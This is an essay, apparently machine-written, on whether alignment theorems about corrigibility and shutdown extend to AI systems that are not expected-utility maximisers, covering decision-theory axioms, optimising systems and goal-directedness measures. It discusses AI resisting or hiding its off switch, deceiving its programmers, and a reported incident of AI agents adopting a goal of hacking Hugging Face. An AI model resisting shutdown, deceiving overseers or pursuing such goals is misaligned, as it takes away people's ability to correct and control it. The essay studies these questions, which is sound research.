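# Do alignment theorems hold for systems that are not expected-utility maximisers?

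## What alignment theorems assume about agents

AI alignment research aims to make artificial systems pursue what their designers intend, and to keep those systems open to correction when they do not. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers define an idealised agent, give it a choice, such as whether to disable its off switch, and prove which option it takes. This agent is usually an expected-utility maximiser, which assigns a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), an early and much-cited paper on switching off advanced AI, uses "rational agents" in exactly this sense.

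It is much less clear whether real AI systems fit the description. A coding agent comes out of training with dispositions that nobody wrote down, and an observer may be able to say with confidence only which outcomes it tends to bring about from many starting points. A steering system is any system identified by such tendencies, whether or not it has beliefs or a utility function. If the theorems hold only for maximisers, they may not cover the machines that people build. To find out, we need to know what being a maximiser requires of an agent.

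### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

In decision theory, an outcome is anything an agent might end up with, such as a holiday destination. In work on AI, it is often a trajectory, meaning a full sequence of states and actions up to the agent's shutdown. Agents usually choose outcomes only indirectly, by picking an action or a policy (a rule for choosing each action given everything seen so far) that makes some outcomes likely and others unlikely. A probability distribution over outcomes is called a lottery, even if it gives a single outcome probability 1. The theory takes an agent's preferences to be a ranking of lotteries.

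A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. For choices under risk, it is not enough for these numbers to represent only the order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin-toss gambles, one between prizes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because its average utility is 3, compared with 2.5 for the second. But if only the order matters, we could equally write 10 instead of 5, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it look better.

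Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, got around this problem by using lotteries to measure utility. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. We can then offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

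That one answer also determines other choices. A ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Bangkok has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. A ticket with an 85% chance of Cardiff and a 15% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.85, so a traveller who maximises expected utility takes the first ticket. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4 and every choice stays the same.

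### The four axioms and what they buy

All of this assumes that the traveller ranks lotteries by their weighted averages. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason for ranking them this way, based on conditions on the preferences themselves. Later authors usually state these conditions as four axioms.

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where this is doubtful, a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone who prefers neither may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap. If they are indifferent, a small improvement to one option, such as a free library card for each new reader, will make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the improvement, they have a preferential gap by definition,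 and completeness fails.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little at each trade to travel round the circle and end where it began, only poorer. (Whether arguments of this sort oblige capable AI systems to satisfy the axioms is a dispute of its own.)

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome can be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a modest gain. Many people reject this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is $10, yet the same people will risk crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. Continuity rules out lexicographic priority, a ranking in which no gain on a lower-ranked aim can make up for any loss on a higher one. An engineer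 who wants a system to rank obeying a shutdown command above every other task, whatever the odds, wants it to have preferences that violate continuity.

Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, describes it as often the most controversial of the axioms. The standard counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is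 greater than 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. Mathematicians call a result of this form a representation theorem.

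Each axiom is used in a different step of the proof. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity then gives, for each outcome, a probability q such that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. This q is the outcome's utility. Independence allows every prize in a lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble, and the ordinary rules of probability then reduce the lottery to a single gamble between best and worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the sum of each prize's probability times its q, which is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. Li has formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, so a computer has checked that the utility function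 exists and is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that the theorem strikingly reduces preferences over uncountably many lotteries to one number per outcome. The "only if" half matters just as much for AI, because no such utility function exists if there is a single preferential gap anywhere in the ranking.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, which is rarely true of real decisions. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that starts from preferences over acts whose results depend on unknown facts, and derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. It requires more axioms, still beginning with completeness and transitivity.

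### A theorem about preferences, not about machinery

The proof does not address how an agent arrives at its choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, says that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. A machine that looked up its choices in an enormous table could satisfy all four axioms without storing any utilities, while one that calculated expected values roughly, with limited computing power, could violate them. Levine considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since exact maximisation means searching an exponentially large space of trajectories.

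Philosophers disagree about whether the numbers describe anything beyond the preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some take utility to be a real quantity such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient way of writing preferences down. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reports that on the standard interpretations preference comes first and the probabilities and utilities are not fundamentally real. For alignment, the safer default is to treat utility as a way of writing preferences down. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, scores actions with an explicit numerical reward. Levine warns that it is often a mistake to read that reward as the trained agent's utility function, especially when the agent meets conditions that differ from its training.

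The word "preference" is also ambiguous. If an agent's preferences are just its dispositions to choose, as many economists hold, then completeness seems automatic, because an agent faced with two options will do something. If preferences are judgements that explain choices, completeness is a substantive requirement, which many philosophers reject. The first reading suits steering systems better because it requires nothing hidden, but it does not guarantee completeness. A system might choose either of two options on different occasions, and still choose either after one of them has improved slightly. Its choices then look like a preferential gap, and a theorist who records them as an exact tie has simply assumed completeness.

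### Corrigible and shutdownable

Many of the theorems are about whether an agent will let people correct it. Soares and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford, set the standard definition. A corrigible agent satisfies at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
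3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must be corrigible too.

Shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility. A shutdownable agent shuts down when asked, and does not try to prevent or cause the request. The philosopher Elliott Thornley adds that the agent must otherwise pursue its goals competently, since an inert object could meet the other requirements. Together, the three requirements are now the usual statement of the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares shutdownability with the 2015 definition of corrigibility, which also requires honesty, repair, and the upkeep of safety measures over time. An agent could obey every shutdown request and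 still lie to its programmers about its work or ignore a broken shutdown button. Thorstad would also drop the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

The 2015 definition is almost entirely about behaviour, so it applies unchanged to a steering system. But in the same paper's formal work, Soares and colleagues use a small model with a shutdown button and state every requirement as a constraint on a utility function U. For example, U must reward shutting down after the button is pressed and must not reward preventing the press. Their difficulties in finding such a U therefore apply directly only to maximisers. A system with no utility function might avoid these difficulties or might face them for other reasons, and the 2015 proofs do not establish which.

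### Three routes to other systems

A theorem about maximisers can reach a steering system in at least three ways, and they ask for different kinds of evidence.

The system may be representable as a maximiser. If its dispositions satisfy the four axioms, a utility function exists and the theorem applies, whatever goes on inside the system. Levine gives the example of active inference, a theory from neuroscience, which can be represented this way only in part. The theory describes an agent by a goal distribution g over the observations it would like to receive, and the agent chooses policies likely to produce observations that are unsurprising under g. If we define the utility of a trajectory as the sum of log g over its observations, this part of the theory is exactly expected-utility maximisation. A second term rewards the agent for what it expects to learn. That term depends on the whole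 spread of futures the agent foresees, so in general no utility function on single trajectories can reproduce it.

The utility function used to represent a system must also be the kind the theorem assumes. For example, a theorem may assume that utility depends only on the final state of the world. A function that fits the system's behaviour only by assigning value to the system's past actions does not meet that assumption.

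A proof may also not need the full expected-utility assumption. Authors often assume expected utility because it is familiar, then use only part of it. Ranking finitely many certain outcomes, for example, requires only completeness and transitivity. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind one of Thornley's shutdown theorems, which include a weakened form of independence but neither completeness nor continuity. Showing that a proof needs less than expected utility takes a close reading of the proof but no new facts about AI systems. However, the remaining premises may still concern preferences over lotteries, and if we know only a system's tendencies, it takes further argument to show that the system has such preferences.

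If both fail, a different assumption may serve in their place. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel that assumes competence. It shows that an agent that succeeds across a large enough family of multi-step goals must carry a predictive model of its environment, which an algorithm can extract from its policy. An observer can test from outside whether an agent succeeds at goals, which makes competence a natural premise for steering systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) deliberately drops two of the classical assumptions to address the shutdown problem. The agent may leave options unranked, and some differences in utility may be too large for any multiple of a smaller one to match. The guarantee then has to come from whatever replaces the dropped assumptions.

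The theorems in the following sections differ in which of these routes they allow. For each theorem, we identify the step of the proof that uses the utility function. We then check whether a steering system can be represented as having such a function, whether the proof works without one, or whether it needs a different premise.

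## Defining a system by the outcomes it tends to bring about

To ask whether a theorem covers steering systems, we need a definition of them that does not assume preferences. The AI researcher Alex Flint proposed one in 2020, defining an "optimising system" as a physical process that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader set of starting points, and keeps doing so if disturbed along the way. Flint calls the broad set the basin of attraction and the small one the target set, which is known as an attractor in dynamical systems theory.

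Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess of x = 1 and reduces (x² − 2)² by repeatedly replacing x with x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). The first step moves the guess from 1 to 1.004, and later steps raise it to about 1.41421. Unlike most programs, this one still reaches the right answer if someone changes its working value while it is running. If they overwrite the guess with 3, the next step takes it to 2.916 and the program still ends at √2.

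Flint's basin includes every number the computer can store, but some of them don't lead to √2. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, a guess of exactly 0 never moves, and a guess of 30 jumps to about −78 and then ever further from zero. Any guess between 0 and 15 leads to √2. We can find the basin's edges by arithmetic, without referring to any beliefs or preferences the program might have.

### A ball, a thermostat and a building site

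Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Flint counts a ball in a smooth valley as a weak optimising system. The ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it is placed and rolls back if we push it halfway up, but it stops short if we reshape it into a cube or build a wall across the slope. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom allows the system to get past the wall. It also makes the system fragile in new ways, because a small change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill.

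A thermostat set to 20 °C brings a room back to that temperature after someone opens a window, unless the weather is too cold for the heater. Turning the dial to 25 °C is harder to classify. If the dial is part of the system's state, the system never recovers from this disturbance, because the room now settles at 25 °C. If the dial is a fixed background condition, the two settings give two steering systems with different target sets. (A system is retargetable if a small change like this can redirect it, and one group of power-seeking theorems relies on this property.) If we instead left the dial at 20 °C and made the sensor read five degrees too low, the room would also settle at 25 °C, and an observer who saw only room temperatures could not tell a new target from a false reading.

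Flint imagines a crew building a house in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning. Only something drastic, such as the death of the builders, ends the tendency towards a finished house.

In all these examples, the target belongs to the whole system, including the valley and the building materials. Flint thinks we often cannot say which part is doing the optimising. A worker could not earn money without a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimising the worker's bank balance. This is a difficulty for alignment theorems, which are about an agent acting on the rest of the world.

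### Death, disorder and the meaning of "small"

If nobody opens the sealed chamber, the food will run out, the builders will die, and everything will eventually decay into a uniform gas. Almost every starting point leads there and almost no disturbance prevents it, so death and disorder look like the most robust targets. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit, so that the builders count as steering towards a house up to some time T. Flint also points out that disorder is not a small target. Nearly all possible arrangements of the chamber's atoms are a uniform gas, so this target set fills almost the whole basin.

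But that depends on counting arrangements of atoms. If a metal bar is hot at one end, its temperature evens out over time. A uniform temperature accounts for nearly all the atomic arrangements the bar could have, but it is only one of countless possible temperature profiles. Flint gives no rule for choosing between these counts. Counting atomic arrangements also implies that no closed system ever moves from a large set of states to a small one, because, as one critic notes, entropy never falls in a closed system. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, to use the critic's example, the box ends in a state with more possible arrangements than it started with.

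The choice of description can also make a target look as small as we like. A program that sets an 8-bit variable to 0 has one target state out of 256. With a 64-bit variable, it has one out of about 18 quintillion, though its task is no harder.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a disturbance. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimising system, because it does not return to its orbit after a push. However, atmospheric drag slowly brings low satellites down, so if the target is wreckage on the ground, a low satellite still reaches it after most pushes. If the satellite has thrusters that hold it in orbit, they count as a disturbance when the target is wreckage, and drag counts as one when the target is the orbit.

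Another critic argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant because, by definition, a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will still reach the target. This is right for disturbances to the variables we track, such as the ball's position, but the argument does not cover changes to things we left out of the description, such as the ball's shape.

The definition also leaves out some systems that we might worry about. A capable AI might guard a chess position against all interference but lose interest once someone moves a piece. Its basin is no larger than its target set, so it does not qualify, however much force it uses to keep people away from the board. But the definition does cover epidemics and runaway global warming. The critic who found the redundancy thinks the missing element is learning, since an agent can steer many different environments without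 knowing in advance which one it is in.

### Outcome influencing systems

A newer proposal casts the net even wider. An "outcome influencing system" is anything that has preferences and capabilities and uses the capabilities to make preferred outcomes more likely. The term covers AI systems, people, companies, governments, markets and diseases. It even covers a bottle cap, which makes water more likely to stay in the bottle. (Flint excludes the bottle cap because spilled water does not go back in.)

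These systems overlap, and each has its own preferences. An employee and their company are different systems, and the employee may be helping the company automate the employee's own job. Distinguishing them is useful for thinking about AI risk, because a group of people can build or sustain something whose tendencies none of them would endorse.

Under this proposal, the roundness of the ball in the valley already counts as a preference for rolling. Adding gravity gives a preference for going downhill, and only adding the hill gives a preference for a particular spot. But it is hard to say where the preference for rolling downhill ends and the capability to do it begins, since both come from the same shape and weight. In a thermostat the two are separate, because the dial can change the target while the heater stays the same. The proposal's author suspects that preference and capability are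 the same thing in the ball, and that they separate only in systems with some small symbolic part, like a dial or a number in memory, that redirects the rest of the system.

The project's only contributor is an independent researcher, who has not yet developed the planned formalism or produced any theorems. The existing theorems do not apply to the project's "preferences" either, because they require a ranking of lotteries, and calling a tendency a preference does not provide one.

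### Rebuilding the argument for AI risk

In a comment on the proposal, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used Flint's definition more ambitiously, rebuilding several core arguments about AI from tasks and target sets without giving the AI a utility function.

Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimising system for that target. This partly separates the agent from its surroundings, because it is based on the difference the object makes. However, it covers only what an object does, which may be less than what it could do. Shah could lock puppies in cages but would not, so someone judging by behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that Shah couldn't. Flint suggests giving the object its target first, for example by entering coordinates into a robot's memory, but admits that, strictly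 speaking, this makes a different object for each task.

Shah defines an object's generality by the number and diversity of the tasks it solves and by how well it performs them, meaning how fast it reaches the target and how much disturbance it can withstand. An AI at least as general as a human is an artificial general intelligence. Like the size of a target set, the number of tasks depends on how we divide them up, so building a chair could count as one task or a thousand.

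Shah also pointed out that accounting software would count as an optimising AI, because the software and an accountant together reliably produce correct accounts. To fix this, Shah tentatively suggests requiring that the system still work under any change in human behaviour. That would exclude the accounting software, but also any AI that needs people to cooperate. Worse, it would make resistance to human interference part of the definition of an optimising AI.

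The argument for risk is that as AIs become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks, and the AIs will become robust to more disturbances, possibly including attempts to turn them off. We may therefore end up with a powerful system that steers towards a target we did not want. Such a target is likely to be bad because human values are easy to get wrong.

The economic forecast is plausible, but the claim about robustness does not follow from the definitions. An AI can become more general by solving more tasks, or solving them faster, without coping with any new kind of disturbance. Coping with one kind is also weak evidence that it can cope with another. For example, a robot that can find a vase after someone has moved it may still stop working when someone cuts a wire. The claim about human values is a separate premise, and Shah acknowledges that we can infer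 little from the framework about what an AI would steer towards.

Shah also argues that if deep learning leads to general AI, it must do so by producing a new optimising system, because deep learning needs so much data that training from scratch on each task could never reach human level. Large language models, which handle many tasks after one main training run, fit this prediction. But it does not follow that the network has a separate objective and searches for ways to achieve it. Another commenter imagined a large predictive model and a simple interface for consulting it, which could solve many tasks only together. Shah replied that the argument was about the whole system.

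Flint suggests that an AI is aligned with a person if adding it leaves the target set of the person's own activity unchanged and affects only how quickly or reliably the person reaches it. But neither Flint nor Shah found a good way to express whether an AI is trying to do what the person wants, because the framework deliberately leaves out the notion of trying.

### Is resistance to shutdown true by definition?

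Suppose we count pressing the off switch as a disturbance that a steering system must withstand. A delivery robot then counts as steering towards "parcel delivered" only if the parcel still arrives after a press. If only a working robot can deliver it, the robot must keep running or start up again. Such a system resists shutdown by definition, but we learn nothing about robots from this, because we have reserved the name "steering system" for those that resist. If we do not count the press as a disturbance, the definition implies nothing about shutdown either way.

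Even if the press does count, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. The first is that the system cannot reach its target once it is off. This fails for a robot that has already handed the parcel to a courier, since it can shut down without affecting the delivery. The second is that the target set does not include being off after a press. If the target is "parcel delivered, or robot off after a press", an obedient robot always reaches it. Until somebody presses the switch, the robot's past behaviour fits this target and "parcel delivered" equally well.

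A shutdownable agent must not try to prevent the shutdown request, but a test of how a robot recovers from a press would miss a robot that hides its switch, because the switch may never be pressed. A more informative theorem would have to derive resistance to shutdown from premises that do not mention the switch, and Flint's definition supplies no such premises.

### Can goal-directedness be measured?

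So far, the observer has chosen the target set. Whether a system's behaviour can determine this choice is disputed, and the dispute has practical consequences. Levine describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how far the mouse is pursuing cheese, they assign a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. For each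 average utility that a mouse could achieve, they then find the most random behaviour that achieves it. The resulting models range from a mouse that always gets the cheese to one that always misses it, and include one that goes left or right with equal probability.

The model that best predicts the real mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a model that gives both moves equal probability, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

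This method does not require the mouse to be an expected-utility maximiser. It also partly answers the question of what "small" means, since it treats a target as small if random actions seldom hit it. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal region larger and measured how goal-directed an optimal policy was towards the reward it had been built for. The score fell as the region grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

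MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about instrumental goals, which are states that a system seeks as a means to something else. If a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. This is because any utility function on the outcome can be converted into one on the intermediate state by giving each state the average utility of what follows it. The theorem holds for any behaviour, so it already covers steering systems. However, it is about how well a goal predicts behaviour in one environment, and we cannot infer from it what the system would do if another route to the outcome became available.

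The score also depends on what we choose to measure. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A system that strongly pursues something we did not think to measure could score close to zero.

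Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random and optimal movement look the same. This is not a strong objection to the measure. If all that matters is ending up in the black hole, the mouse scores zero, which seems right because its choices make no difference. But the example shows how far the measure is from the definition given by Flint, who accepts that a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle is an optimising system. The mouse and its black hole seem to be one too.

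The problem of granularity is more serious. The mouse might be trying to get this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and all three goals fit what it does in the grid. Further experiments could separate these three, but we can always add another condition to a goal and get a new one that fits the results so far. The delivery robot's two targets are an example, and whether the robot is safe to switch off depends on which one it has.

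Looking inside the system might help identify what it has learned to do, though one attempt at this failed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about modern AI systems, since the networks were linear and the classifiers had only the raw weights.

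*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behaviour alone can identify a goal: the observer can see everything and design new environments, and the agent generalises perfectly to those environments and maximises utility optimally. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. For steering systems, the result is also circular, because identifying what the system maximises in this way requires assuming that it is a maximiser.

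*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends utility-relative measures because they at least make the observer's interpretation explicit. The paper models human override as a loss to the agent and derives the sign of this effect for any objective that meets certain premises about persistence, so it does not matter which of these objectives we attribute to the agent. This is a good way to deal with disputes about goals in general, since we don't need to settle them if a theorem's conclusion holds for every goal that fits the behaviour. But the paper assumes that the agent comes close to maximising some objective, so its result does not extend to every steering system.

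*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that goals do not always depend on an observer. On its account, an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal, but an autonomous organisation such as a living thing generates its own most basic goal, which is to keep itself going. A tree might therefore have a target set of its own, but this does not give us a way to find the target of an AI system that does nothing to maintain itself.

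### Treating a system as if it were an agent

Other researchers accept that goals are attributed and study which attributions are consistent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, begin with a full description of how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. They then look for an imagined environment with a success signal, in which the system's behaviour maximises the chance that success occurs at least once. This environment need not resemble the real one. Together with its signal, it represents what the system can be said to believe and to be trying to do.

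We might expect only some systems to pass this test, but every system does. The imagined environment could be one where success is certain whatever happens, just as a constant utility function fits any behaviour. So McGregor and colleagues also ask when there is an interpretation that makes the system's behaviour uniquely optimal, and show that this is true of exactly the deterministic systems. A system that randomises cannot be uniquely optimal, because if tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, then always taking one of them is just as good. (This can fail for systems with limited memory. A driver who cannot remember which junctions have gone by may do best by turning off at random.)

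This is a strange way to pick out agents, because a rock that does the same thing whatever happens passes the stricter test and a language model that samples its words at random fails it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

Their work also shows how attributed beliefs depend on attributed goals. Suppose a system's behaviour is optimal for some imagined environment. After the system acts and receives an observation, its behaviour is still optimal if we update that environment by Bayes' rule and also assume that the system has not yet succeeded. We need this assumption because the goal is to succeed at least once, so the system's further actions matter only if it has not already succeeded.

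*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds constraints on how a system's internal states are interpreted. A POMDP is a standard model of decisions by an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. Biehl and Virgo assign a belief to each internal state, and require that the beliefs update by Bayes' theorem and that the system's actions be optimal given its beliefs. These requirements rule out arbitrary interpretations but may still allow several. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), which developed the approach for beliefs alone, points out that a system's dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

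### What a target set leaves open

To describe a steering system, we need a set of possible states, the dynamics by which they change, and a target set. Alignment theorems usually need more. For example, to say that an agent chooses its best option, we have to know its options. The dynamics determine what the delivery robot will do from any state, including states that we push it into, but they don't specify what else it could have done. We can supply the options ourselves by drawing a boundary around the robot and treating its motor commands as choices. It is much less clear where to draw such a boundary for a tree or a ball in a valley.

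A target set also leaves out the system's beliefs, as the thermostat with the faulty sensor showed. If the delivery robot keeps running after someone presses its off switch, it may be steering towards staying on, or it may have failed to register the press. These faults need different repairs, but a target set does not distinguish them.

We also cannot infer from a target set how a system ranks outcomes it does not bring about. Suppose the robot can deliver to the front door or the back door, both are in its target set, and it always uses the front. It may prefer the front door, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between the two. For outcomes outside the target set, such as losing or destroying the parcel, we do not even have regular behaviour from which to infer a ranking.

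A steering system need not maximise expected utility, even if we fill the gap by giving every outcome in the target set a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. With those utilities, the robot's expected utility is its probability of delivering the parcel, so a maximiser would always take the route with the best chance. A steering system only has to reach its target from a broad range of starting points, and it could do that while regularly choosing a route with a 90% chance of success over one with a 95% chance.

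## Must a capable steering system have a utility function?

If every capable steering system maximised the expected value of some utility function, we could apply theorems about maximisers to all of them without knowing how they work. A very short argument correctly shows that they all do, but it doesn't help.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot makes two choices. It takes the high road or the low road, and then, after someone presses its off switch, it stops or keeps going. This gives four possible trajectories. If the robot takes the high road and stops, we can assign that trajectory a utility of 1 and the other three 0, so the robot has maximised utility. If it takes the high road and keeps going, we can assign the 1 to that trajectory instead, and the robot has still maximised utility. Rohin Shah has pointed out that we can do this for any behaviour,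 including that of a robot that only twitches.

After the first choice, both functions fit the robot's behaviour, just as its two possible targets did. So we can't predict what it will do when someone presses the switch just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. A theorem that held for every utility function on trajectories would hold for both the function that favours stopping and the one that favours going on, so it could not rule out either. Useful theorems therefore restrict the utility function, and one that we copied from the robot's behaviour will not usually meet their restrictions.

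This is consistent with the result that no utility function represents preferences with a gap, because that result concerns a ranking of all lotteries, including ones the agent never faces. The trick only has to fit what the robot does, and it works by treating every trajectory as a separate outcome. It even covers an agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that if an apple now and an apple later are different outcomes, these trades don't form a circle, and the agent may have got exactly what it wanted.

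Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that training would remove such preferences, because reinforcement learning scores policies on later results and a policy that goes round in circles usually scores poorly. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption about how people train AI systems, not part of the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests counting a utility function only if it gives a shorter way to predict a system's behaviour than describing its mechanism. This rules out the twitching robot, whose utility function is just a list of its twitches, but it does not show that capable systems pass the test.

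### The coherence argument

A more serious argument starts from the idea that capable systems do not waste what they value. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2007, then runs as follows:

1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
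2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So a utility function represents the preferences of every sufficiently advanced AI system.

The usual support for premise 1 is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. We can build one from an example by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?* Suppose an AI orders pizza for David and John, who score three toppings like this:

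| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

The AI prefers one pizza to another exactly when both people do. It therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others. No utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, but pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

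Suppose the AI has a mushroom pizza. A trader offers to swap it for anchovy and, if the AI accepts, will then offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If the AI trades only for pizzas it prefers, it refuses the anchovy, because John's score would fall from 2 to 1. It keeps the mushroom, which scores 1 and 2, when it could have had pepperoni, which scores 2 and 3. Decision theorists call this a single-sweetening money pump, because the option the AI misses is an improved version of the one it has.

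An AI that is willing to trade whenever it has no preference between two options can end up with something it likes less than what it started with. Suppose it prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. It may swap pepperoni for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom. If it tosses a coin over each trade, it has a one in four chance of ending up with mushroom.

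Both failures come from looking at one trade at a time. Elliott Thornley proposes that the AI compare whole sequences of trades, discard any that ends in a worse result than another available sequence, and choose freely among the rest. In the sweetening case, the possible results are mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. The AI discards mushroom because pepperoni is better, and may end up with either of the others. In the reverse case, it may keep pepperoni or trade it for anchovy, but it must then refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom. This never requires it to act against a preference, because it has none between anchovy and mushroom. So an agent can keep its preferential gaps and avoid both failures, as long as it knows which trades are coming.

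### What the cited theorems prove

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" establish premise 1. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that does. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive a utility function from conditions on preferences, and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, but they don't constrain the agent's preferences. Omohundro's derivation leaves out completeness.

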